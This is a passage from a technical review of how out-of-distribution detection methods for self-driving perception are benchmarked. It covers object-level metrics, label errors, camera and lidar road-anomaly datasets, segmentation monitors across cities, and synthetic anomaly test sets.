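| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| goat | "pedestrian" | flag | flagged |
| shopping trolley | "bicycle" | no flag | mislabelled |
| mattress | no box | no input | ignored |
| ladder | no box | no input | ignored |
| cardboard box | no box | no input | ignored |
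| shadow | "car" | flag | false flag |

Unknown recall and nOSE are both 1/5 = 20%, and unknown precision is 1/2 = 50%. The standard protocol would cover only the boxes on the goat, the trolley and the shadow. The system flags two of these three, so the miss rate would be 33%, although the system misses 80% of the unknown objects.

### Similar objects get boxes, distant ones do not

*FindMeIfYouCan* also divides the OOD images by their similarity to the training data. For models trained on Pascal VOC, the near split contains objects that resemble a known class, such as foxes, which resemble dogs, and laptops, which resemble televisions. The far split contains other objects. For models trained on BDD100K, all OOD images form a "farther" split, because they resemble driving scenes even less. Montoya and colleagues inspected the images by hand and removed those with known objects.

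Each OOD detector's threshold accepted 95% of the boxes on in-distribution images. Averaged over several object detectors, recall of unknown objects was about 14% in the near splits. In the farther splits, it was about 3% for scores that use the model's outputs and about 9% for scores that use only its features.

The table shows individual results on these splits. RT-DETR is a newer, transformer-based object detector. GEN measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread, and LaRD measures how unusual the features in an intermediate layer are. The "ignored" column is 100% minus unknown recall and nOSE.

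| Training data and OOD split | Object detector and score | AUROC | Unknown recall | nOSE | Ignored | Unknown precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VOC, COCO near | Faster R-CNN, GEN | 87.4% | 26.1% | 14.3% | 60% | 73.8% |
| VOC, COCO far | Faster R-CNN, GEN | 84.5% | 11.0% | 8.7% | 80% | 65.2% |
| BDD100K, COCO farther | Faster R-CNN, LaRD | 96.6% | 4.2% | 0.7% | 95% | 21.0% |
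| BDD100K, COCO farther | RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | 99.1% | 25.0% | 0.2% | 75% | 33.0% |
| BDD100K, OpenImages farther | RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | 99.7% | 14.9% | 0.0% | 85% | 12.4% |

The last row has an almost perfect AUROC but an unknown recall of 15%. The OOD detector flagged nearly every box on an OOD image, but most unknown objects had no box. A better OOD score could hardly help Faster R-CNN in the third row, because its boxes matched only about 5% of the unknown objects.

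In object detection, unknown objects that resemble the training classes are easier to detect than dissimilar ones, whereas in image classification far-OOD images are usually easier. An object detector trained on dogs will often draw a box around a fox, which gives the OOD detector a chance to flag it, but the object detector tends to treat less similar objects as background.

nOSE is higher for near objects, but much of this difference comes from the missing boxes. Montoya and colleagues also conclude from it that near objects are easier to confuse with known ones, though similarity to a known class seems to matter much less once an object has a box. Among the COCO objects that got a matching box from Faster R-CNN, GEN left 35% mislabelled in the near split and 44% in the far split. On OpenImages the shares were 48% and 44%.

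The farther splits contain ordinary photographs from COCO and OpenImages, so both the objects and their surroundings are unfamiliar to a model trained on driving scenes. The 3% figure is therefore not an estimate for debris on roads. The model might draw a box around a mattress on asphalt more often, or less often if the mattress looks like part of the road.

AUROC and FPR95 give some indication of how well a detector finds unknown objects. Across all methods, object detectors and OOD sets, Montoya and colleagues found correlations of 0.56 to 0.70 in absolute value between these two metrics and most open-set metrics, but no correlation with unknown precision. A developer could therefore use AUROC to rule out weak OOD scoring functions, but not to estimate how many unknown objects a vehicle will detect.

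### Known objects among the unknown

Although ignored objects inflate the standard results, errors in the test data can unfairly lower them. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of the benchmark's OpenImages set using a model that recognises over 500 classes. The search found 220 objects of known classes in 104 of the 1,852 images. As in the ImageNet test sets that Bitterwolf and colleagues audited, an OOD detector loses points for correctly accepting such objects.

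These images make up less than 6% of the set, but known objects account for 12.8% of detections with Pascal VOC as the ID dataset and 13.8% with BDD100K. The share of detections is higher presumably because detectors draw most of their boxes around objects they recognise. The contaminated images raised FPR95 by 9.9 points for VOC and 5.6 points for BDD100K.

The reverse error occurs when ID test images contain unknown objects. Wu and colleagues estimate that 17% of the BDD100K test images and 9% of the VOC test images contain at least one, though both estimates depend on the accuracy of the model that searched the images. If the object detector labels a camel in an ID image "horse" and the OOD detector flags it, the benchmark records a false alarm. To keep 95% of the boxes counted as ID, the OOD detector needs a more lenient threshold, so it misses more unknown objects elsewhere.

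Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting results with and without atypical known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. Excluding these objects lowered the nearest-neighbour score's FPR95 from 54% to 45% on one dataset pair. They identified the atypical objects with a distance-based technique, which may favour distance-based scores. The results that include atypical objects are more relevant to vehicles, because a hazard can be an unusual-looking member of a known class, like the pedestrian in Tempe whose bicycle changed her outline.

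### Training an object detector to ignore unknown objects

Wu and colleagues also propose changing the object detector itself. They collected about 2,000 images of objects that resemble the known classes but do not belong to them, then fine-tuned the object detector on these images and the original data. They treated the new objects as background, so the object detector learned to draw no boxes around them.

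Wu and colleagues measured the effect by counting the boxes the object detector drew on 1,000 near-OOD and 1,000 far-OOD images, filtered to exclude known objects. The table gives the counts for YOLOv10, a fast object detector, trained on BDD100K. The nearest-neighbour filter is an OOD detector that removes boxes it classifies as unfamiliar.

| Version | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Reduction in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
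| original | 701 | 666 | |
| original with nearest-neighbour filter | 363 | 371 | 46% |
| fine-tuned | 133 | 85 | 84% |
| fine-tuned with nearest-neighbour filter | 80 | 47 | 91% |

The abstract attributes a 91% reduction in false detections to fine-tuning, but that figure includes the filter. Fine-tuning alone reduced false detections by 84% and lowered accuracy on known objects by about one percentage point. With Pascal VOC, the reduction was 67% from fine-tuning alone and 86% with the filter.

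These large reductions would help with shadows or advertisements that a model mistakes for cars. But an object detector reaches the ideal count of zero by drawing no boxes on unknown objects. In the street scene, fine-tuning might remove the "pedestrian" box from the goat and the "bicycle" box from the trolley. The false detection count would improve, but unknown recall would fall from 20% to 0%.

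For the mattress, a wrong label such as "car" may be safer than no label, because the planner would probably still brake for it. The remedy is more defensible in a vehicle with another system, such as lidar, that detects obstacles without classifying them.

### The cost of complete labels

As Montoya and colleagues acknowledge, open-set metrics need correct labels for all unknown objects. Their own test images contain some unknown objects without labels. The metrics count a false positive if the system flags one of these objects, but no error if it ignores one.

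One missing label can change the scores substantially in a small test. If the annotators of the street scene had forgotten the goat, the same detections would give an unknown recall of 0/4 and an unknown precision of 0/2. If they had forgotten the ladder, unknown recall would rise from 20% to 25%. The low unknown precision in the farther splits may therefore partly reflect missing labels.

Complete labelling is expensive because annotators have to draw a box around every object in every image, including objects that are not on any class list. They must also agree on what counts as an object. A mattress clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a puddle, a manhole cover or a heap of leaves does. For driving, annotators could label only things on or near the road, but the test would then ignore everything else.

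AUROC does not require complete labels, since it needs only images without known objects. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kinds of metric. If complete labels are too expensive, researchers can at least report the share of OOD images in which the detector predicts no box, which requires no labels.

### Recent results on the old benchmark

Not all newer work has adopted the corrections. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) cites *FindMeIfYouCan* and *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, an earlier conference paper by Wu's group, but its main comparison still uses the standard benchmark, counts every box on an OOD image as OOD, and reports AUROC and FPR95.

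Box size and contact with the image border affect the OOD scores of known objects, a problem that does not arise when each image gets one score. When one threshold was set for all BDD100K boxes to give 5% false alarms overall, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 37% between groups of boxes. The OOD detector PLUM compares each box only with boxes of known objects that have a similar size and the same border contact, which narrowed the range to between 3% and 6%. The effect of box size matters on roads because distant objects produce small boxes.

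Lee, Park and Kang also checked for shortcuts by scoring boxes that contained only background. If PLUM responded only to objects, these boxes should give an AUROC of 50%. The AUROC was within six points of 50% with BDD100K as ID, but it was 73.5% with Pascal VOC as ID and OpenImages as OOD. Part of PLUM's 94.5% AUROC on the latter pair may therefore come from differences between the two photo collections.

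With BDD100K as the in-distribution dataset, PLUM reached an AUROC of 95.1% on COCO and 97.5% on OpenImages. PLUM scores the boxes produced by a Faster R-CNN and adds none of its own. The Faster R-CNN appears to be the same one that Montoya and colleagues tested. In their test, its boxes matched only about 5% of the labelled unknown objects in COCO images, so at a similar confidence threshold PLUM could flag at most about 5% of those objects.

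## Real corner-case datasets for camera and lidar

The COCO and OpenImages objects that these detectors overlooked appeared in ordinary photographs. Testing premise 4 properly requires unknown objects on or near a road, in frames like those a vehicle records. Corner-case datasets supply such frames.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) used crops of cars, pedestrians and other objects from two driving datasets as ID data and the whole ImageNet test set as OOD data, although some ImageNet pictures may show cars. As in the other dataset pairs, the ID and OOD images differ in camera and source as well as content.

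### How researchers collect road anomalies

Road debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year between 2011 and 2014, according to AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety figures cited in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025). But a single test vehicle rarely encounters any. Nekrasov and colleagues recorded several hours of driving on public roads, and only two of their 70 sequences with anomalies come from those recordings. They staged the other 68 on quiet roads, with two people watching for traffic, a third placing the object, and a fourth driving past at no more than 50 km/h.

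Most camera datasets also rely on staging. Lost and Found (2016) shows small obstacles on German streets, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes, on which most of these segmentation networks train. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out that Lost and Found labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both, and removes those images for its own tests. The Fishyscapes benchmark corrected the labels of a subset of Lost and Found.

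Chan and colleagues added two datasets. RoadAnomaly21 contains street photographs from the web that show, for example, an animal or an unusual vehicle. RoadObstacle21 contains photographs they took of objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany.

CODA (2022) takes its corner cases from the validation recordings of existing driving datasets. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest set, which combines staged objects with some that the vehicle encountered by chance. It covers clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather, as well as night driving.

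| Dataset | Sensors | Source of anomalies | Size | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost and Found (test set) | camera | staged | 1,203 frames, 1,864 anomalous regions | pixels |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | camera | subset of Lost and Found | 100 public and 275 hidden frames | pixels |
| RoadAnomaly21 | camera | web | 100 images, 262 regions | pixels |
| RoadObstacle21 | camera | staged | 327 images, 388 regions | pixels |
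| CODA | camera and lidar | existing recordings | 1,500 frames | boxes |
| STU | lidar and 8 cameras | 68 staged sequences, 2 found | 9,982 scans | lidar points |
| DriveOSS (OOD part) | lidar and 6 cameras | staged and found | 33 sequences, 8,037 scans | lidar points |

The number of frames is a poor measure of variety. The 1,203 Lost and Found frames come from 13 scenes, and some are nearly identical because they were sampled densely from video. Counts of the dataset's object types range from 9 (Chan and colleagues) to 42 (*AD4AD*, a 2026 evaluation of anomaly detection methods for driving).

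The datasets also define anomalies differently. In RoadAnomaly21, an anomaly is anything in the image that fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, wherever it appears. RoadObstacle21 counts every object on the road as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known, which avoids having to decide whether a van is a kind of car. In DriveOSS, an object outside the known classes counts as an anomaly only if it is on or right next to the drivable surface, so a bench on the far side of the pavement does not count. This is close to Rahmani and colleagues' view that an odd object far from the road poses no difficulty for the vehicle.

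### Average precision and the small obstacle

All of these datasets except CODA measure average precision (AP) over pixels or lidar points. To compute it, one sorts all pixels from most to least unfamiliar and lowers the threshold step by step. At step $n$, the precision $P_n$ is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, and the recall $R_n$ is the share of anomalous pixels that the OOD detector has flagged so far. AP averages the precision over the steps at which recall rises:

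$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\, P_n$$

If two of ten pixels are anomalous and they rank first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first and 2/4 at the second, so AP is 75%.

Every pixel has the same weight, so large objects dominate the score. Suppose a test contains a nearby mattress that covers 9,900 pixels and a distant brick that covers 100. An OOD detector scores every mattress pixel higher than any road pixel, and every brick pixel lower than any road pixel. It has missed one of the two obstacles, yet its AP is about 99%. Its false alarm rate at 95% detection (the field's usual FPR95) is 0%, because the mattress alone provides more than 95% of the anomalous pixels. Obstacles in RoadObstacle21 vary even more in size, from 18 to 77,435 pixels.

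Chan and colleagues therefore also score each connected anomalous region as one unit. For a labelled region $k$, let $\hat K(k)$ be all flagged patches that touch it and $A(k)$ the pixels of other labelled regions. The adjusted overlap is

$$\text{sIoU}(k) = \frac{|k \cap \hat K(k)|}{|(k \cup \hat K(k)) \setminus A(k)|}$$

The region counts as detected if this overlap exceeds a limit $\tau$. Leaving out $A(k)$ means that one flagged patch across two neighbouring obstacles loses nothing for failing to separate them. A flagged patch is a false alarm if no more than a share $\tau$ of its area lies on labelled anomalies. The summary score is

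$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

with TP for detected regions, FN for missed regions and FP for false patches. In the example with the mattress and the brick, $F_1$ is 2/3, or 67%, despite the AP of 99%.

The table shows results on RoadObstacle21. Misses and false patches are for $\tau = 0.5$, and the last column averages $F_1$ over limits from 0.25 to 0.75.

| Method | Pixel AP | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Obstacles missed, of 388 | False patches | Mean $F_1$ |
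| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1% | 0.8% | 177 | 158 | 54.2% |
| SynBoost | 70.3% | 3.1% | 185 | 363 | 40.4% |
| Road inpainting | 52.6% | 47.1% | 131 | 586 | 40.2% |
| ODIN | 21.2% | 15.4% | 312 | 1,079 | 10.0% |
| Softmax confidence | 15.7% | 16.6% | 326 | 1,503 | 6.9% |

Maximised entropy, which trains the segmentation network to be uncertain about extra OOD images, misses 46% of the obstacles and produces about one false patch for every two images, even though its pixel scores are close to perfect. Road inpainting, which reconstructs the road and looks for differences from the original, has a much lower AP but misses the fewest obstacles of the five. It also produces nearly four times as many false patches.

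This criterion for a miss is strict, because a vehicle may not need an exact outline. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.25 still leaves maximised entropy with 136 misses. Chan and colleagues also looked for anomalies on which a method flagged no pixels and found a conspicuous number among the smallest. Some of those obstacles are small because they are far away, so a vehicle may still detect them later, with less time to brake.

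Two choices in the standard evaluation make the results look better than they should. It uses the threshold that gives the best pixel-level $F_1$ on the labelled test data, but such labels are not available in service. It also discards flagged patches smaller than 50 pixels. For maximised entropy, this filter is sensible because it removes 600 of 758 false patches without losing any detections. However, the smallest obstacle has only 18 pixels, so a patch of at least 50 pixels around it can have an overlap of at most 0.36 unless the patch also covers another obstacle. The filter therefore makes that obstacle undetectable at $\tau = 0.5$.

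RoadObstacle21 evaluates detectors on only about 39% of its pixels and Lost and Found on about 15%, mainly the road surface and the obstacles, so an OOD detector could do well even if it wrongly flagged every shop window. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) therefore tests its method on both the road region and the full frame of Lost and Found to see how it behaves away from the road.

### Camera and lidar results

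Reported AP is much higher for camera than for lidar. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) reports an average AP of 90.9% over five camera benchmarks, with a false alarm rate of 2.5% at 95% detection. The best baseline on STU's lidar data has an AP of 5.2%.

| Method on STU | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | AP | Objects found |
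| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep ensemble (three networks) | 86.7% | 58.1% | 5.2% | 16.8% |
| Void classifier (trained on unlabelled regions) | 86.0% | 78.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% |
| Largest logit | 84.5% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 26.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout (50 passes with random units switched off) | 61.5% | 82.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |

At an AUROC of 87%, which would look respectable on an image benchmark, catching 95% of the anomalous points means flagging more than half of all normal points. The methods again rank differently in the object column than they do by AP. The largest logit finds the most objects, counting only those with an overlap above 50%, but it also raises many more false alarms.

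The gap between 91% and 5% is not the effect of the sensor alone. Hölle and colleagues train on synthetic outliers, which the ensemble on STU does not. A comparison of similar methods looks different:

| Method | AP, RoadObstacle21 (camera) | AP, Lost and Found without known classes (camera) | AP, STU (lidar) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.7% | 36.2% | 0.1% |
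| Void classifier | 9.2% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

The ensemble does better on lidar than on either camera dataset, even though the chance level, which is the share of anomalous pixels or points, is lower for lidar. Chance is about 0.3% for RoadObstacle21 and 0.8% for Lost and Found, but well below 0.1% for the lidar dataset STU, where a typical scan has a few dozen anomalous points out of around 100,000. The networks also differ, so the table cannot isolate the sensor's contribution.

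Since the STU baselines were published, *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) and *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) have proposed methods designed for lidar and tested them on STU.

Camera images can also be the harder input. Chan and colleagues tested their camera methods on a dataset of small obstacles whose designers chose poor lighting to show the value of adding lidar. SynBoost, the best method there, missed 1,100 of 1,203 obstacles even with the lenient limit of 0.25.

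### Thin points and unnamed background

Distance is a clear disadvantage of lidar. An object of width $w$ and height $h$ at distance $r$ spans angles of about $w/r$ and $h/r$. If the laser beams are $\Delta\alpha$ apart horizontally and $\Delta\beta$ vertically, the number of points on the object is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{w\,h}{r^2\,\Delta\alpha\,\Delta\beta}$$

The number of lidar points on an object falls with the square of its distance, so an object with 80 points at 10 metres has 20 at 20 metres, 5 at 40 metres and about 3 at 50 metres. The number of camera pixels on an object falls at the same rate but starts much higher. Most STU anomalies have fewer than 50 lidar points on average.

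STU's scores exclude the hardest cases: objects with fewer than five lidar points and everything beyond 50 metres. The distance limit is there because the SemanticKITTI recordings, which supply much of the training data, have labels only up to 50 metres, although STU's annotators labelled anomalies as far away as 150 metres. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so the published scores don't measure detection at the distances that matter on a motorway.

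Sparse points also make shapes ambiguous. In their review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) name sparse and incomplete scans as a key difficulty, because the same object can look quite different from another angle or distance. In one STU scan, a network labels a chair on the road "other vehicle" with high confidence. Nekrasov and colleagues found that networks commonly mistake large anomalies for vehicles or pedestrians. As with a mattress labelled "car", such a mislabel may be safer than no label at all. Li, Kang and colleagues see the geometry in lidar data as an advantage, and a raised solid object in the lane is an obstacle whatever its class.

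The second problem is the background. Street scenes are full of benches, bins and advertising posts that have no class of their own. SemanticKITTI puts them in a leftover class, "other object", which networks usually see in training without learning to name it. OOD detectors tend to flag such things, and different tests treat the flags differently:

- STU marks these objects as unlabelled and ignores them, so flagging a bin costs nothing.
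- DriveOSS ignores permanent fixtures away from the road, but counts a small bin on or beside the road as an anomaly.
- *Neural Distribution Prior* reuses SemanticKITTI as an OOD test by declaring the leftover classes anomalous, so flagging a bin is correct.

An OOD detector that reacts to every bin could therefore look harmless in the first test and excellent in the third, but on a vehicle it might raise an alarm on every street. The STU annotators also checked the baselines' predictions to find known objects that the annotators had missed, and excluded those objects from scoring. This made the labels more accurate, but it also removed some of the baselines' false alarms. A new method would still be penalized for false alarms on known objects that remain unlabeled.

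### What each way of collecting leaves out

The images in RoadAnomaly21 come from the web, and people who post a photo of an animal on the road usually had a good view of it. The anomalies cover 4.1% of the image on average, about 40 times as much as the obstacles in RoadObstacle21. Their large size makes them easier to detect than most objects a vehicle should notice in time, but the unfamiliar surroundings make detection harder. Chan and colleagues found that OOD detectors fitted to the statistics of Cityscapes perform worse when the scene looks different. The Mahalanobis score has an AP of only 20% on RoadAnomaly21, but 55% on the Lost and Found images, whose obstacles are tiny and whose streets resemble Cityscapes.

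Staging objects lets researchers control their size and distance but makes the scenes less realistic. Nekrasov and colleagues picked objects that do not occur in the training data, which keeps the labels unambiguous but excludes borderline cases such as a bicycle lying on its side. Spotters can only guard a slow, quiet road, so the recordings contain little fast traffic and no cargo that is still sliding. A score on staged objects may therefore overstate performance on a busy motorway.

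*AD4AD* raises a separate objection, that every image in RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 contains an anomaly. These datasets can measure false alarms on the normal parts of their images, but not how often an OOD detector would interrupt an ordinary drive.

Recordings from normal driving are not staged, but they contain only what the fleet happened to encounter. Nekrasov and colleagues also criticise CODA because some of its corner cases, such as traffic cones and barriers, may occur in the training data. This overlap is acceptable when testing whether a detector can find difficult objects, but not whether it can find unknown ones.

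A collector can also mine recordings for objects that a model got wrong, which biases comparisons between models. Suppose two object detectors, A and B, each miss 200 of 1,000 unusual objects, and their errors are independent, so they share about 40 misses. If the collector keeps only the 200 objects that A missed, A misses 100% of the new dataset and B misses about 20%, although they are equally good. Real models' errors tend to overlap more than this, which narrows the gap but doesn't remove it. Mining with an OOD detector's flags instead favors that detector, because it has already caught every object in the dataset.

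Weather coverage is also limited. *ClimaOoD* (2025) describes the early road sets as mostly clear-weather scenes and the later ones as small. DriveOSS covers more conditions, but its test set has eight clear sequences and only two for each of the other four conditions. About 77% of its anomalous test points come from the clear sequences, so a single score over all points would mostly reflect performance in clear weather. Less than a tenth come from snow, so an OOD detector could fail completely in snow and still detect more than 90% of the anomalous points.

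### A segmentation monitor outside its home dataset

An OOD detector has to work on ordinary streets in another town, even when there are no corner cases. Henriksson and colleagues tested this with three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes. Their monitor computes the Mahalanobis distance between the network's output at a pixel and the typical output for the predicted class, and rejects the pixel if the distance is too large.

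They define coverage as the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction, and risk as one minus the overlap between predicted and true regions among those pixels. Their hypothetical safety requirement is at most 15% risk and at least 50% coverage. The ranges below are over the three networks.

| Test data | Overlap before rejection | Monitor's AUROC | Coverage at 15% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
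| Cityscapes, new cities | 80–82% | 0.88–0.89 | 98–99% |
| KITTI-360 validation (Karlsruhe) | 71–75% | 0.72–0.79 | 46–93% |
| A2D2 (south-east Germany) | 53–69% | 0.61–0.69 | 0.01–43% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 0.61–0.73 | 0.06–0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.54–0.69 | 0.01–0.2% |

On BDD100K's American streets, limiting risk to 15% would mean discarding more than 99% of the image. Even the best network could keep half of the pixels only at a risk of almost 29%. Rejecting a pixel also doesn't make the road safe. Henriksson and colleagues note that it only signals that the vehicle should proceed with caution, and a vehicle with no usable pixels has little information to drive on.

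The monitor's AUROC is highest on Cityscapes, where the network makes few errors, and lowest on the data where the network makes the most. For one network, stricter rejection even increased the risk on several datasets, because the monitor removed more correct pixels than wrong ones. A developer who validated the monitor only on Cityscapes would not have seen these problems.

Some of the loss comes from differences between the datasets rather than from the monitor. A2D2 splits certain Cityscapes classes into finer ones, such as cobblestones and normal street, so some of the measured errors are differences in labeling. Some BDD100K cameras do not face straight ahead. Henriksson and colleagues call the comparison unfair for such reasons. However, they also set the range of thresholds separately for each image, which makes the results too good because a vehicle cannot do this while driving.

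The ranking of the networks also changed. PSPNet had the best overlap on Cityscapes, but a DeepLab network with a ResNet-101 backbone was best on the other four test sets in the table, and it led PSPNet by more than ten points on both parts of BDD100K. A developer who chose by the Cityscapes result would have picked the wrong network for those four sets, though three networks are too few to support a general rule.

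### Do rankings carry over to the road?

The most direct evidence would be a rank correlation between OOD detectors' scores on an image benchmark and their detection rates in recorded driving. Chan and colleagues come closest to this, because they run the same methods on four road datasets. The table gives Spearman rank correlations calculated from their pixel AP values for the ten methods with results on all four.

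| | Fishyscapes Lost and Found | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found without known classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| RoadObstacle21 | | | 0.60 |

These correlations are moderate, and two methods account for much of them. Maximised entropy and SynBoost, which both use extra OOD data, take the first two places on every dataset. Among the other eight methods, the correlations range from −0.07 to 0.60. A clear lead on one road dataset is therefore decent evidence that a method will lead on another, but the order of the remaining methods is very little help in predicting how they will rank elsewhere.

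A method chosen for its results on one dataset can do badly on another. Embedding density, which estimates how common a pixel's features are in Cityscapes, ranks third of the ten methods on Lost and Found, with an AP of 61.7%, but last on RoadObstacle21, with 0.8%. Both datasets show staged obstacles on roads. The streets in Lost and Found resemble Cityscapes, while RoadObstacle21 includes gravel, bricks, cracked asphalt and wet leaves, which the method presumably flags as anomalies. Chan and colleagues also split RoadObstacle21 by road surface and found no method that performed consistently on all surfaces.

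Three of the ten methods (softmax confidence, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score) come from image classification, so their results are a small test of premise 4. ODIN beats softmax confidence on all four road datasets and the Mahalanobis score beats it on three, so their advantage over softmax mostly carries over to road scenes. Their level of performance does not carry over. On RoadObstacle21, all three have an AP of at most 21.2% and miss at least 312 of the 388 obstacles. Chan and colleagues conclude that such methods do not generalise well to finding anomalies in road scenes.

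GradNorm's results are less favourable to the image benchmarks. It trails softmax confidence on OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet, yet it was the best of seven older OOD detectors on frames with real obstacles in Keser and colleagues' experiments. The two tests used different networks, and the detectors may have responded to unfamiliar streets in those frames rather than to the obstacles. The comparison is therefore another reason to doubt that benchmark results transfer to driving, but it doesn't measure how well they transfer.

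Accuracy on known classes cannot replace such a test. Yan and colleagues choose one threshold using DriveOSS's validation anomalies and apply it unchanged to the test set, where each point must get either one of the 19 known labels or the label "outlier". They report substantial gaps between a model's accuracy on known classes, its ranking of anomalies and its performance when it must do both at once.

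Chan and colleagues warn that readers may mistake a benchmark like theirs for a safety guarantee, and state that it cannot certify fitness for road use. Their comparison does not use errors recorded in service, so even a perfect correlation between two of their datasets would show only that two collections of mostly staged or photogenic anomalies agree.

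## Synthetic anomalies as test data

Real road anomalies are slow to collect, and most real datasets depend on staged objects anyway, so many researchers make anomalies with software. Premise 5 of the inference from benchmark to road requires test anomalies to be realistic and numerous. Software can produce any number of images, but they may not be realistic.

### How researchers make them

| Kind | How the test image comes about | What may give it away |
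| --- | --- | --- |
| Pasted object | someone cuts a mattress out of one photograph and pastes it into a street scene | hard edges, wrong light, odd size or place |
| Filter | software adds noise, blur or fog to an ordinary frame | the same artificial pattern in every altered frame |
| Simulator scene | a simulator renders the street and the mattress together | nothing within the set, but every image differs from a photograph |
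| Rendered object | software renders a 3D model of a mattress and merges it into a photograph | smooth surfaces, missing camera noise |
| Painted object | a diffusion model fills part of a photograph from the prompt "a mattress" | strange textures, or no mattress at all |

In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) made Fishyscapes Static by pasting objects from 12 classes, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, into Cityscapes street images. They chose sizes and positions largely at random, so a sofa can hang in front of a building. They also added artificial fog to some images to stop entrants from comparing them with the known originals. They describe the fog as covering only the normal pixels, so a detector might find an object just because it looks clear in a foggy street.

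Painting objects into a photograph avoids the hard edges left by pasting them. *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation* (de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to find the road in a photograph and a diffusion model to paint an object onto a random patch of it. The first model then outlines the new object to produce the label, and the pipeline discards the image if that model finds no object. This check removes failed paintings, but it presumably also removes objects that are hard to recognise, such as a grey mattress on grey concrete, and an OOD detector is likely to miss those too.

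Painting can also fail in a way that such a check misses. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes*, prompted a diffusion model to replace known objects with unusual ones, and found 1,307 cases in which it had replaced a car with another car. If those cars were left in a test set, they would be known objects labelled as OOD.

### What a valid synthetic test must do

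A synthetic test can stand in for a real one if it ranks OOD detectors in the same order as real anomalies do, and if the detectors fail on both for the same reasons. The second condition matters because developers also use tests to find faults. Suppose an OOD detector misses synthetic mattresses because the diffusion model makes them too smooth, but misses real ones because they look like concrete. Fixing the first fault would raise the test score but would not help the detector find real mattresses.

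Researchers could use pairs of images to check why an OOD detector fails. They would photograph a road with a mattress on it and the same road empty, then paste or paint a similar mattress into the empty photo. A detector that flags the synthetic mattress but not the real one is reacting to the editing.

### Pasted objects compared with real ones

Blum and colleagues ran the same methods on objects pasted into images and on the real obstacles of Lost and Found, partly to expose methods that "detect image inpainting instead of anomalies". They also built Fishyscapes Web, a dataset updated every three months with newly pasted objects from the web. The table ranks six of their 11 methods by average precision (AP). The last row gives Spearman correlations with the real set over all 11 methods.

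| Method | Static | Web, March 2019 | Web, June 2019 | Real obstacles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding density, minimum over layers | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Embedding density, weighted layers | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Bayesian DeepLab (random units switched off) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Void classifier | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab (predicts a spread of class probabilities) | 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
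| Softmax confidence | 11 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Correlation with real obstacles | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.69 | |

Test sets with pasted objects separate weak methods from better ones, but the method that scores best on them is not the best on real obstacles. The top method on Static has an AP of 62.1% there and 4.3% on the real obstacles. Much of that drop comes from the smaller size of the real obstacles, which lowers the chance level from 2.5% to 0.3%, but size alone would not explain why the ranking of methods changes.

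Results from the two Web editions suggest that the way objects are pasted affects scores. For the June edition, Blum and colleagues added motion and depth blur to the objects and changed their colour processing. The leading method's AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while Dirichlet DeepLab's rose from 27.7% to 43.6%. Blum and colleagues take this change as a sign that density methods are sensitive to visual appearance, but the June edition also contains new objects, so the processing may not account for all of it. Better blending also brought the ranking of methods somewhat closer to their ranking on real data.

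The ranking on real obstacles is also uncertain, because only three of the 11 methods have an AP above 5% on them, so small differences decide most of the ranks. Dirichlet DeepLab has the highest false alarm rate at 95% detection on both Static and the real set. A later entry to the same benchmark, from *Dense outlier detection and open-set recognition* (2021), led by a large margin on Static. It also had the lowest false alarm rate on the real obstacles and came a close second in AP, so a good result on pasted objects can carry over to real ones.

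### Painted objects compared with real ones

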